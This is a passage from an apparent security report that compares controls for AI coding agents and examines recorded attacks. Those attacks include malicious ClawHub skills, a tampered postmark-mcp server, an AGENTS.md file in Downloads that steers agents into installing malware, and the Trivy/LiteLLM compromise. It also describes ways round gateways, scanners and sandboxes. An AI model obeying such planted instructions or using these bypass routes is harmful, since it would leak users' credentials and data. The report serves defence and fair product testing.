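If the company has a gateway in front of the ticket server, the assistant sends the call to the gateway first. The gateway can identify the user from the login, read the tool's name and inputs, and compare them with the company's policy. It then forwards the call, refuses it, or removes the key and forwards the rest. It can also inspect the server's reply before the model reads it. SkillGate, the scanner by Yang and colleagues, works as this kind of proxy and can block malicious skill text that arrives in an MCP reply.

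The gateway usually has less context than the assistant. It handles the ticket call but not the developer's request or the agent's reading of the key file. If the agent sent the key out with a shell command, that would bypass the gateway entirely. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect. A gateway for remote MCP servers reliably covers one of them, and one that also handles local servers covers three.

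A policy can also fail silently at a gateway that lacks the information needed to apply it. In Shaw's system, a rule that limits which internet addresses an agent may contact counts as "not applicable" to a call that contains no address, and the call goes ahead. A company that relies on such a rule should test it at each enforcement point.

Some gateways also reduce the number of tool descriptions that reach the model. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that give the model a full list of tools with three that let it search for the ones it needs. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools or data succeeded in 47% of cases with full lists and 31% with search. The agents completed about as many harmless tasks either way (87% and 85%). Almost all the difference in attack success came from attacks hidden in tools. Search gave no clear protection against instructions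 hidden in data, like those on the web page in the example.

Search is slower than full tool lists when there are few tools and faster when there are many. Tasks took an average of 30 seconds with search and 21 with full lists. After the team added 1,500 irrelevant tools, tasks took 39 seconds with search and 64 with full lists.

### The operating system's records

Programs open files, start other programs and make network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Monitoring software can record these operations, and some products can also block them. In the example, it would record that Claude Code opened the key file and later exchanged data with the ticket service. The record of the connection would not include the tool's name or the text of the ticket, so it would look like the record for any other ticket.

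Elastic points out that ordinary endpoint software can't distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's own, because both run under the same account. The software could still block any access to the key file. But agents often have good reasons to read files that contain credentials, such as a project's connection settings, and blocking all such reads would interrupt normal work. Elastic suggests learning how many of these reads are normal for a machine and investigating a sudden increase.

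The kernel's records are most useful when a program does something the assistant never requested. If a local MCP server reads the key file by itself, the read still goes through the kernel.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits in advance which files and addresses an agent can reach, so nobody has to judge each call. If it blocks the folder that holds the cloud key, the agent can't read the key or copy it into the ticket. But if the key is in the project folder, the agent can read it, and the sandbox will let the ticket through because the agent needs the ticket service for its normal work.

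*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes containers and small virtual machines as ways to isolate agents. A container shares the machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or a careless setting could let an agent escape. A sandbox on the laptop also doesn't control what a remote MCP server does with the data it receives.

The table compares the four controls, assuming that each one works and that the sandbox contains the local server.

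| Action | Hook | MCP gateway | Operating system | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent puts the key in a ticket through a remote server | Can block the call | Can block the call or remove the key | Records the file access and a normal connection | Prevents it if the key file is off limits |
| Agent sends the key to an unknown address with a shell command | Can block the command | No information | Can block the file access or connection | Prevents it if the file or address is off limits |
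| Local server secretly reads the key during a normal call | Receives only the normal call | Receives only the normal call, if it handles local servers | Can block the file access | Prevents it if the key file is off limits |
| Background process continues after a command ends | Can block only the original command | No information | Can block later operations | Its limits still apply |

Toyoda and colleagues tried 15 actions with real agents and controls. An assistant's permission checks and a gateway together covered all seven calls to MCP tools but none of the other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a connection. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, covered seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Combined, the two setups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. In a separate run, a block on outgoing traffic prevented both direct network connections.

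The test used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. The analysis understates the protection in at least one case. The hook by Sharma and colleagues blocks a file change before it reaches the disk, which contradicts the assumption that checks inside the assistant can't cover Claude Code's own file tools.

### Rules and models

The simplest way for these controls to decide what to block is a set of rules about actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a product that sorts each command into one of 33 classes, such as credential access, and applies the company's policy for that class. An attacker can't get a dangerous command through by arguing that it is harmless, but the product can fail to recognise the command as dangerous. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways that kept the same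 effect, and the product recognised 75% of them. It recognised none of the three cases in which the danger was spread over several commands, because it examines one command at a time.

A model can judge whether an action fits the user's request. A rule could recognise the cloud key by its format, but probably not a paragraph from a confidential contract, whereas a model could recognise that neither belongs in a ticket about a slow web page. However, the model may also read text written by the attacker, and its verdict can depend on how an action is written. Shaw cites a test of five specialised guards, which check agents' tool calls. Four of them had false positive rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher when the same actions appeared as shell commands, while guards based on frontier models were stable.

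Rules can raise many false alarms too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70% of successful attacks in a standard test but also 29% of harmless runs.

Checking rules is much faster than running a model. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) found that hooks that only record events added roughly one or two milliseconds. *CATP* (2026) found that a hook that checks rules and saves evidence added a median of 85 milliseconds with both Claude Code and Codex. On Shaw's laptop, a decision took 44 milliseconds through the hook and 92 through the MCP gateway.

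SkillGate takes about 0.14 seconds to clear a file by rules alone and 2.2 seconds if a model has to check it. If checks on an agent's actions took as long, 100 of them would add 14 seconds with rules alone and almost four minutes with a model. Using rules first and a model only for doubtful cases is a sensible compromise, but the model never examines an attack that the rules miss.

### What kernel records add to detection

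*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the kernel's records help to detect attacks. The team recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5. Each session ran in its own container, so the team knew which operations belonged to it. For each session, they saved the kernel's records, the list of MCP tools and the transcript of the agent's work. The attacks included malicious requests from users, instructions injected into files and web pages, and tampered MCP servers, which the team made by modifying 31 real ones.

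The team compared ten detectors, from small statistical classifiers to language models, using the kernel's records, the application's records (the tool list and transcript) or both. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

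In the hardest test, the detectors had no examples from the family of attacks they had to detect. The classifier XGBoost scored 0.75 with kernel records alone and 0.85 with both kinds of records. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both, but the highest score, 0.92, came from a small Llama model that the team trained on kernel records alone.

Kernel records and application records help detect different attacks. When the attacks came from the same families as the training examples, the average score for secretly copying data into a log was 0.98 with kernel records and 0.59 with application records. For misleading references in retrieved documents, the average was 0.70 with kernel records and 0.91 with application records, because such an attack changes what the agent reads without causing unusual operations.

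The team also ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on the tool lists from 1,907 sessions with MCP servers, and compared it with four of their own detectors on 1,871 of these. In this test, the team's detectors had examples of the same attack families.

| Detector | Evidence | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco mcp-scanner, rules only | Tool list | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with examples but no extra training | Both kinds of record | 73.2% | 7.3% |
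| TabPFN | Both kinds of record | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Both kinds of record | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Kernel records | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Cisco's scanner flagged 116 of the 731 malicious sessions, and it flagged the other sessions at about the same rate. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed how a server behaved without changing its tool list, so no scanner that reads only the list could have found them. The scanner's rules also missed malicious descriptions that avoided the phrases they match. The measured false positive rate probably overstates the scanner's errors, because some sessions labelled harmless included a tampered server whose attack did not happen, and correctly flagging that server would count as a false alarm.

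By contrast, the default rules in Falco, a widely used rule engine for Linux servers, flagged every session, so both recall and the false positive rate were 100%. The rules treat starting a shell, reading certain system files and writing hidden temporary files as suspicious on a server, but Claude Code does all of these things in normal use. Even ranking sessions by the number of rules they triggered was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.57.

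The trained detectors would probably do worse outside the laboratory. When the team hid internet addresses and most temporary file names from the Llama model and retrained it, its score on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Some of the hidden information would be useful in practice, but the simulated attacks also sent data to reserved test addresses that real attackers would not use. On a different agent, TabPFN's score fell to 0.66, mainly because it relied on temporary files that Claude Code always creates.

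The study also examined only completed sessions, so it didn't test whether a detector could stop an attack in time. It left out agents in code editors and desktop applications, where it is harder to tell which operations belong to which session. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, the Llama model would raise about 26 false alarms for each attack it caught.

### Scanning a skill and permitting an action

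Taneja and Weber argue that a scan at publication and a check at execution serve different purposes. The scan is meant to detect malicious skills, while the check determines whether a particular agent may take a particular action on a particular machine. For example, a skill might tell the agent to download an installer from a reputable company and run it immediately. That could be acceptable at a two-person startup but forbidden at a bank.

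Pheo employees applied the rules of a product their company sells to 29,257 skills that ClawHub's three scanners and its final review had all rated clean. The product flagged 705 of them for instructions that include an action many companies forbid, usually downloading and running code. One publisher was responsible for 506 of the flagged skills. The employees checked 100 of the 705 by hand and found that the product was right about 92, none of which showed signs of malicious intent. This supports the paper's argument, though the number of skills matters less than it seems because so many contain the same installation command.

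They also had an agent follow the instructions in 39 skills. It ran 144 commands, only two of them exactly as written. Another 50 were of a class that did not appear in the skill's code. All 50 were in the general class for shell commands, and none was in a more dangerous class than the skill's own instructions, so they may be only weak evidence that reading a skill is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

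In another experiment, the agent tried a forbidden action with 23 of 53 cleared skills, and the product stopped it every time. This is weak evidence of how much the product would miss, because the experiment used the same rules to label actions as forbidden and to block them. In an earlier version, the agent tried forbidden actions with only 4 of 54 skills. The authors think this was mainly because it couldn't run commands and never reached the installation step.

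They are unusually open about the product's defects. An earlier version let through commands that matched no rule, and the measurement scripts discarded errors without counting them. The product can still mistake text that an agent writes to a file for a dangerous command. An agent that can run shell commands could also edit the settings that install the hook. The rules are not public, so customers can rerun the product but can't inspect how it classifies a command.

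A check on individual actions also can't replace a scan. In the paper's example, a skill sends messages to a fixed recipient through ordinary tool calls. Each call may look normal, and the problem is only visible in the skill's instructions. The paper suggests that a scanner's warning about a skill should make the run-time check stricter, but it doesn't test this.

Malice and permission are distinct, but a company can check permission before run time as well as during it. The reviewer of the release-notes skill applied the company's own rules before approving it. A run-time check is still needed for what no reviewer can predict, such as a command the agent makes up or an instruction it finds on a web page.

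### False alarms and approval by habit

A low false positive rate can still mean many interruptions, because agents act so often. Elastic's logs contain roughly 240 events per person per day. If half of those were separate actions, a control that wrongly stopped 1% of them would interrupt each person about once a day, or about 1,000 times a day across the company's 900 users.

Many products ask the user to decide in doubtful cases, which protects the company only if the user reads the prompt. Taneja and Weber cite OpenClaw's observation that people turn on unattended mode once the prompts come faster than they can read them. Approving prompts by habit gives no more protection than turning them off, and an attack approved this way will appear in the log as authorised by a person.

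In the experiment with 53 skills, the product stopped the agent 170 times, or about three times per skill. Letting ordinary shell commands run without approval would remove 145 of these interruptions. But the product also classes any command it doesn't recognise as an ordinary shell command, so this setting would let some disguised attacks through.

Another option is to stop asking the user for approval after several approvals in a row. Pheo's product does this for less serious actions, after ten by default. Taneja and Weber calculate that if 26% of an agent's actions were unacceptable, the chance of ten acceptable ones in a row would still be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, a company would need 59 in a row. The calculation assumes that the actions are independent and that the user would reject a bad one. Approvals from a user who approves everything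 are not evidence that the agent is reliable, however many there are.

It is therefore better to leave users with few decisions. A company can use a sandbox to keep agents out of files they never need, and block the most dangerous classes of action without asking the user. It can then prompt users only with questions they are well placed to answer, such as whether a customer's name belongs in a public ticket.

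## How the products fare against recorded attacks

How much a product helps depends on when it detects an attack. A scanner that recognises a malicious skill a week after the news breaks protects only the people who install it after that. Public records of four attacks are detailed enough to work out what discovery, an audit, an approved list and run-time monitoring could have detected, and roughly when. The attacks are the ClawHavoc skills, the postmark-mcp email server, an instruction file in a Downloads folder, and the compromise of the Trivy scanner and the LiteLLM package.

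### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded many skills to ClawHub disguised as products such as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and automatic updaters. The documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section had instructions to install a helper program. The helper was malware that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

*ClawHavoc*, by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It reports that seven accounts published 386 more on 31 January, 354 of them from a single account. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* also counts 386 skills in this wave, but dates them to a three-day period and counts another 28 in the days before it. Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February. A GitHub advisory on 3 February announced that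 maintainers had removed the skills by hand.

The earliest skills were therefore online for about a week and most of the others for up to three days. On 5 February, after the removal, Antiy CERT could still reach 60 malicious packages from one account, downloaded 14,285 times in total. The number of victims is unknown, because a download doesn't show that anyone installed the helper program.

Published totals range from 341 to 1,184 because they cover different things.

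| Count | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi, 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT, 5 February | Malicious packages in the hub's history, including removed ones, from 12 accounts |
| 824 | Koi, 16 February | Koi's updated total, after the hub had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills to the main campaign. The other six used different methods, such as a backdoor hidden in working code. The later total of 824 includes skills in about 25 new categories. Antiy CERT's count is the largest of the three but is older than the 824, so the counts don't show steady growth. Its count is probably higher because it includes packages that the hub had already removed, and it may also count several versions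 of one skill separately. Only the 341 gives a reasonable estimate of the malicious share of the hub at one moment, about 12%.

An audit could have caught many of these skills. On 2 February, VirusTotal (2026) reported that its AI analysis had classified as malicious all 314 skills it had examined from one account. No antivirus engine flagged the finance skill that VirusTotal gave as an example. The AI analysis evaluates a skill's instructions to users, so it might well have produced the same result on 31 January. But VirusTotal published its results a day after Koi, and ClawHub did not yet use the service to check submissions.

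Run-time monitoring could have helped only if the agent installed the helper itself. Many of the instructions were for the user to paste a command into a terminal or open a downloaded program. When the user does this, the agent does nothing unusual, so a hook or MCP gateway has nothing to block. Endpoint software could have stopped the malware itself, but not reliably. Antiy CERT lists a Mac sample that only 26 of 65 antivirus engines detected.

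ClawHub has failed to stop some attacks even after they, or similar ones, were made public. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) judged that ClawHub's new checks could effectively block attacks like ClawHavoc, although its audit also found a skill with a remote-control backdoor that had passed them. On 17 May, an account published the two trading assistants described earlier, and ClawHub's scanners did not block them. Unit 42 found that they had the same structure as the ClawHavoc skills but used new servers. It also found a skill whose file the attacker had padded to 22 MB, more than many scanners will process. Another company had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all of these skills after Unit 42 reported them.

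### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published postmark-mcp, a local MCP server that let agents send messages through Postmark. The early versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

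Koi Security reported the change on 25 September, eight days after the release. The developer deleted the package from the npm registry after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed. The package had been downloaded roughly 1,600 times. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, by assuming that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use.

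A discovery tool could have listed the server from the day someone configured it, which would have helped a company find its affected machines on 25 September. Neither discovery nor another scan of the tool description would have revealed the new line of code. Comparing the two versions' code would have revealed the extra recipient immediately, and pinning the server to an earlier version would have kept the change out.

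Monitoring is weak against this attack. The agent called the tool with the correct recipient and the server then added the second one, so a hook or gateway would have received a normal call. The server was supposed to send messages to Postmark, so a firewall or kernel record would show an ordinary connection to an approved service. The extra address was visible only inside the encrypted request and in Postmark's own records of sent mail.

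### An instruction file in Downloads, October 2026

Many coding assistants read a file named AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat its contents as standing instructions. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious one, of unknown origin, in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but included instructions that led the agent to try to install a malicious npm package. Forever, which sells monitoring for agents, says its product blocked the installation before any code ran.

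Forever's product recognised the package but not the attack. The package belonged to a campaign that was already public by 6 October, when *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the campaign had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. Forever Security describes blocking a known malicious package as "ordinary", and its staff found the instruction file only by investigating the alert. The case does not show whether the product would have stopped an unknown package, or an instruction to use an ordinary command to send out a file.

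*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of test attempts with Codex. Most of these used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated machine. For Claude Code, Forever wrote a different file, which exposed a login token in about half of the tests. The campaign's known malware is for Windows, but the file found on the customer's machine used a macOS feature, so it isn't clear how much harm the package would have done on that machine.

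Forever also demonstrated a web page that saves such a file to Downloads without a click. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, someone still has to start an agent in that folder. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but a company could count if a single employee did so once. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever's report is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

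NVIDIA had already demonstrated that a compromised software library could write a malicious AGENTS.md file and steer Codex with it, so the claim that the industry had not documented this kind of attack is only partly right. Forever added the use of a folder that any website can write to, and an example from a real machine.

An inventory of add-ons would probably not include the instruction file used in this attack, because it is not a skill, plugin, extension or MCP server. Few companies would think to audit the Downloads folder either. However, the file's instructions included adding an MCP server to Codex's settings. A discovery tool could have found that entry afterwards, and an approved list that identifies local servers by their start command could have blocked the server. If the agent had already changed the settings when Forever's product stopped the installation, someone also had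 to remove the new entry, because Codex would otherwise load the server in every folder.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents work as designed. That seems too strong, since the companies could change the design, for example by having the agents ignore instruction files in Downloads unless the user approves them.

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically with each new build. On 19 March 2026, attackers used credentials kept from an earlier breach to publish a malicious release of Trivy. They also redirected nearly all the version tags of the GitHub component that runs Trivy in automated builds. The altered code collected passwords and access keys from the build systems.

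The researcher Paul McCarty was among the first to warn users publicly. Aqua withdrew the malicious release after about three hours, but the altered tags stayed in place for about twelve. Thousands of projects used the component. The number that ran it during those hours is a better measure of the damage but is harder to establish.

One affected project was LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call models from many providers through one interface. Its build system ran Trivy. On 24 March, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The maintainers traced the theft to the Trivy compromise. PyPI blocked the versions within hours, but the package normally gets millions of downloads a day.

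A developer at FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because a computer froze. An MCP plugin in Cursor had installed the new version of LiteLLM as a dependency, and a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, the theft could have continued for longer. A coding error by the attackers also helped the defenders in the Amazon Q attack.

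An inventory of plugins and MCP servers could have listed the Cursor plugin, but it would have listed LiteLLM only if it included each add-on's dependencies. Auditing the plugin the week before would not have helped, because the attack did not require changing its code or instructions. Pinning components to fixed versions did help. Projects that had pinned the Trivy component to a full commit hash did not receive the altered code through its tags, and LiteLLM's maintainers reported that their official container image was safe because its dependencies were pinned.

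A vulnerability scanner can introduce the kind of attack it is meant to prevent. LiteLLM's maintainers added Trivy to make their releases safer, but attackers got in through it. A scanner has to read a project's files and needs frequent updates, and many build systems run it in an environment that holds the credentials for publishing the finished software.

The products in this market create similar dependencies. Endpoint software often has high privileges on every laptop, hooks run before each of an agent's actions, and a gateway may hold access tokens for dozens of services. An attacker who controlled updates to any of these would reach more machines than one malicious skill could. Users also have to trust the source of smaller tools. After ClawHavoc, Koi offered Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against its database, and people could install it from ClawHub itself. Two weeks later,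 Koi reported that the new malicious skills included fake security scanners.

This is a reason to treat security products like other add-ons, not to avoid them. A company can pin the scanner's program and still download new vulnerability data daily, since Trivy keeps the two separate. It can also run the scan in a job that has no publishing credentials and can connect only to the addresses it needs. If LiteLLM had set up its build this way, the malicious scanner could have stolen much less.

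### What each function could have detected

In the table, "demonstrated" means someone reported the result in the actual case. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the function works, assuming the company had installed and configured the product correctly.

| Case | Discovery | Audit | Approved list or pinning | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Inferred: lists the skill once installed; identifies affected users from 1 February | Demonstrated: AI analysis judged 314 skills malicious by 2 February, after disclosure | Inferred: blocks unapproved skills from 27 January | Inferred: endpoint software may stop the malware; hooks miss commands the user runs |
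| postmark-mcp | Inferred: lists the server from its first configuration, but not the change | Demonstrated: Koi found the changed behaviour within eight days | Inferred: an earlier pinned version keeps the change out on 17 September | Inferred: sees a normal tool call and a normal connection |
| Downloads folder | Inferred: misses the file, but can find the added MCP server afterwards | Inferred: could flag the file, if anyone scans that folder | Inferred: can block the added MCP server when Codex tries to load it | Demonstrated: blocked a known malicious package before it ran |
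| Trivy and LiteLLM | Inferred: finds LiteLLM only if the inventory includes dependencies | Inferred: can find the new code if someone compares versions before installing | Demonstrated: pinned components and fixed dependencies avoided the malicious versions | Inferred: can detect a program reading many credentials and contacting an unfamiliar address |

Only four of the 16 results are demonstrated, and all four come from the companies or maintainers involved. Approved lists and pinning look best because they could have acted first in most of the cases, but three of their four results are inferred. Those results also hold only if a reviewer would have refused the add-on. A busy reviewer might have approved a ClawHavoc skill with 500 lines of convincing documentation, since many legitimate skills also need a helper program.

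Discovery looks weak in the table because it rarely stops an attack. It helps on the day an attack is announced, because a company with a good inventory can find every copy of a package like postmark-mcp in minutes instead of having to ask its developers.

### Eight scanners and three malicious skills

ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* compares eight scanners on three malicious skills that used the same attack server as the recorded ClawHavoc campaign. Five of the eight scanners detected the first skill, and five detected the second. The results table covers only seven scanners for the third skill, and three of them detected it.

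The text names agentvet as the best scanner because it detected all three skills, but the detailed results imply that agentguard and aguara did too. Cisco's skill-scanner and nova-proximity detected none.

All the scanners ran offline and without AI analysis. In the larger test by Yang and colleagues, Cisco's scanner did far better with an AI model turned on, so its zero here is weak evidence of how it would do with one.

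The sample of three skills is also far too small to rank the scanners. A scanner that catches half of all malicious skills would catch all three in one test out of eight by luck. That calculation understates the chance because it treats the skills as independent, and these three came from one campaign. A single rule for a known server address or a typical command could catch several of them. The skills were already known to be malicious, so a scanner's developers could have written such a rule after the attack.

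In the second half of the comparison, which may be more useful, ramimac.me examined the five skills that each scanner rated most severe, 35 in total after removing overlaps. The AI agents that reviewed these skills judged none of them malicious. About a third were security tools, which contain examples of malicious commands so that they can detect them. These included all five of the skills that one scanner, caterpillar, rated worst. Another scanner, which looks for invisible characters, gave its highest severity ratings mostly to skills with emoji in their documentation.

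An analyst starting at the top of any of these lists would have spent the first hours on harmless skills, even if the scanner had detected all three malicious ones further down. The scanners score a skill by adding up its findings, so a long, complicated skill can easily outrank a short malicious one.

### Why vendors' accounts are weak evidence

Most of what is publicly known about these attacks comes from security companies, and much of their research is good. Koi's audit, for example, led to the removal of hundreds of malicious skills. But a company's report can be right about an attack and still show very little about the company's product.

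One reason is that vendors added some of their detection after the attack. Koi ends its ClawHavoc report with an offer to show how its product "would have caught this activity before execution". Clawdex, the tool Koi released with the report, checks skills against a database of skills that Koi's audits had already flagged, so it protects people who look up a listed skill later but could not have protected anyone on 31 January. Antiy CERT likewise states that Antiy's engine "now" detects the samples. Adding detection rules after an attack is normal and useful, but catching that attack with them doesn't show how the product would handle a new one.

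Vendors also choose which cases to publish. Suppose a product stops five attacks in a year and misses 45. The company could publish five accurate articles about its successes, and readers could not distinguish it from a competitor that stopped all 50. Forever's article describes one success and doesn't count the harmful actions its product let through. The company may not have such a count, since it can't list attacks that nobody noticed.

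Reports that a product missed an attack are more informative than claims that it would have caught one, because outsiders can check them more easily. However, vendors usually report misses by other companies' products. Unit 42 showed that five malicious skills had got past ClawHub's checks, and anyone could confirm that ClawHub had not blocked them. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells competing protection. The report says that Palo Alto Networks customers are "better protected" from such threats, but it gives no results for the company's own products on the five skills.

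The strongest evidence from a vendor would be a dated record made before the attack was public. If a company could produce a warning about a particular ClawHavoc skill that it sent to customers on 29 January, that would demonstrate early detection. It would not show how many harmless skills the company had also warned about that week.

### A fair test of whole products

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of complete products in this category, although laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives regularly run such tests on antivirus software. Research teams have tested skill scanners, MCP scanners and detectors for agent sessions, but a company buys a combination of these parts with its own settings, updates and support. Tests of the parts may not predict how the combination performs, because one part may compensate for another's weakness or two may fail in the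 same way.

A fair test would need attacks that are newer than the product. A laboratory could stop updating the product on a set date and test it only with samples that appeared later. Many products get their verdicts from an online service whose updates customers can't stop. For those, the laboratory should test new samples on the day it finds them, or build its own and keep them secret. It could run the same samples again a week later to measure how fast each vendor catches up, which also matters to buyers but is different from how well the product detects new attacks.

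The attacks should cover malicious code, malicious instructions, changes after approval and flaws in legitimate add-ons. Based on the four cases in this section, they could also include less obvious routes, such as an instruction file outside any project, a command that the user runs by hand, and a malicious dependency several levels below the add-on.

The test also has to include ordinary add-ons, in much larger numbers than the malicious ones. Among them should be password managers, backup tools and security scanners, which have good reasons to do alarming things. Agents should also do normal work on the test machines for several days, so the laboratory can count how often each product interrupts them.

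Vendors should agree to their settings before the test and keep them fixed, including any strict blocking, for both the attacks and the ordinary work. For products that use a language model, the report should name the model and its version.

For one attack, a test could go as follows.

1. The laboratory runs the attack on a machine without the product, to confirm that it works.
2. It repeats the attack on an identical machine with the product, using fake credentials and the same agent and task.
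3. It records when the product first warns about the attack, when it blocks anything, and when data leaves the machine or another harmful change takes place.
4. It checks what remains afterwards, such as a changed setting or a program that still runs.
5. It repeats both runs several times, because agents don't always behave in the same way.

The runs without the product are essential because, in Forever's tests, Claude Code exposed the token only about half the time. A laboratory that ran the attack once, and only with the product installed, might credit the product with stopping an attack that failed because of the model.

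Recording when each product detects an attack would also distinguish products that receive the same score for detection. A product that flags postmark-mcp before installation prevents the whole loss, but one that raises an alarm after a week would get the same credit, even though the company has already lost a week of email. The report could give the share of attacks that each product stopped before installation, before the first harm, after the first harm, or not at all.

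Such a test needs enough attacks to distinguish between products. If a product stopped 45 out of 50, its true rate on similar attacks could be anywhere from about 78% to 96%, so a competitor that stopped 42 would not be clearly worse. The laboratory should give vendors time to fix the problems, then publish every miss in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. It should also choose the products itself and not let vendors withdraw after seeing their results. Otherwise, the published table would have the same bias as the vendors' own articles.

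## Who sells these products and whether the category will last

Most large companies that sell protection for agents started with another kind of security product, and that background still shapes what they do well. Several have filled gaps by buying specialist companies, some only about two years old. A customer therefore has to consider who will own a product in a few years as well as what it detects.

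### Where the sellers started

Endpoint security companies already have software on their customers' laptops, so they can add agent discovery with an update, as CrowdStrike and Microsoft have done. Their software keeps good records of programs and files, but it often can't tell an agent's commands from the developer's.

Snyk and GitGuardian come from code security, where Snyk looked for known flaws in the packages a program uses and GitGuardian looked for passwords and keys left in code. Checking skills and MCP servers is a natural extension of this work, because developers install them in much the same way as packages.

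Identity companies manage logins and access keys. Astrix, for example, protects the keys, tokens and service accounts that automated systems use, according to Security Boulevard's *Cisco Fortifies AI Defenses with Acquisition of Astrix Security* (2026). Products like this can revoke an agent's access even if nobody knows how an attack worked. These products are less useful for a coding assistant that runs under the developer's own account, since revoking that access would often lock out the developer too.

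Network companies inspect traffic. F5, which sells equipment and software for managing and protecting network traffic, bought the discovery company SurePath AI in June 2026. Techzine's *F5 launches AI Security Platform and buys SurePath AI* explains that SurePath's product traces agents' tool calls and MCP connections from redirected traffic, without connecting to each application. The product should work with any assistant, but not with a local MCP server whose messages never leave the laptop.

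Cloud security products check the settings and permissions of systems that a company runs on rented servers. Microsoft sells these as well as endpoint software, and its inventory of agents includes those on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms. Cloud products suit an agent that answers customers' questions in the cloud, but they don't help with a skill stored on someone's laptop.

The agent specialists designed their products for agents from the start. One of them, Geordie AI, won a startup contest at the 2026 RSAC security conference. Its product finds agents in code, in the cloud and on endpoints, maps each agent's tools, skills and connections, and monitors what the agent does, according to Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026).

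These groups are starting to merge. In November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion, which would let one company secure both laptops and the traffic that leaves them.

### Three products and the four jobs

Few products do all four jobs (finding agents and add-ons, auditing them, restricting where they come from, and monitoring agents at work) equally well. The table compares Cisco's free tools with two commercial products, CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian and Zenity. The information on Falcon Guardian comes from *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), and the information on Zenity comes from *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026). A dash means these articles describe no such function, though the product may have one.

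| Job | Cisco's free tools | Falcon Guardian | Zenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | DefenseClaw lists agents and add-ons | Maps agents | Maps agents, their tools and their data |
| Audit | Separate scanners for skills and MCP servers | Will use Dreadnode's tests of MCP servers | Flags insecure infrastructure and excessive permissions |
| Restrict the source | DefenseClaw can block items outside its registry | – | – |
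| Monitor and block | Run-time checks in DefenseClaw | An administrator can shut down an agent and cut off its network access | Checks each action and can block it or shut down the agent |

Products sold under the same heading can do very different things. Zenity's audit might find that an agent can change a database it only needs to read, but it would not reveal a malicious script in a skill. Falcon Guardian's new "kill switch" works only after a person notices the problem and presses it, which may be too late because an agent can leak a key in less than a second.

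### Free scanners and built-in controls

A company can do much of this work without buying a new product. Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent give away their scanners. Skill-vetter, a free skill, was the most accurate scanner in the test by Yang and colleagues. Claude Code, Copilot and Codex let administrators restrict what developers install. A company can also use hooks to write its own checks, as Elastic did for its logging.

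Microsoft can also build agent security into products its customers already have. Every new agent in Copilot Studio gets an identity in Microsoft's login system, according to KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition* (2026). Microsoft is also adding controls on sensitive data in prompts and responses. Customers may still need a more expensive licence for some of these features, but they don't need another supplier.

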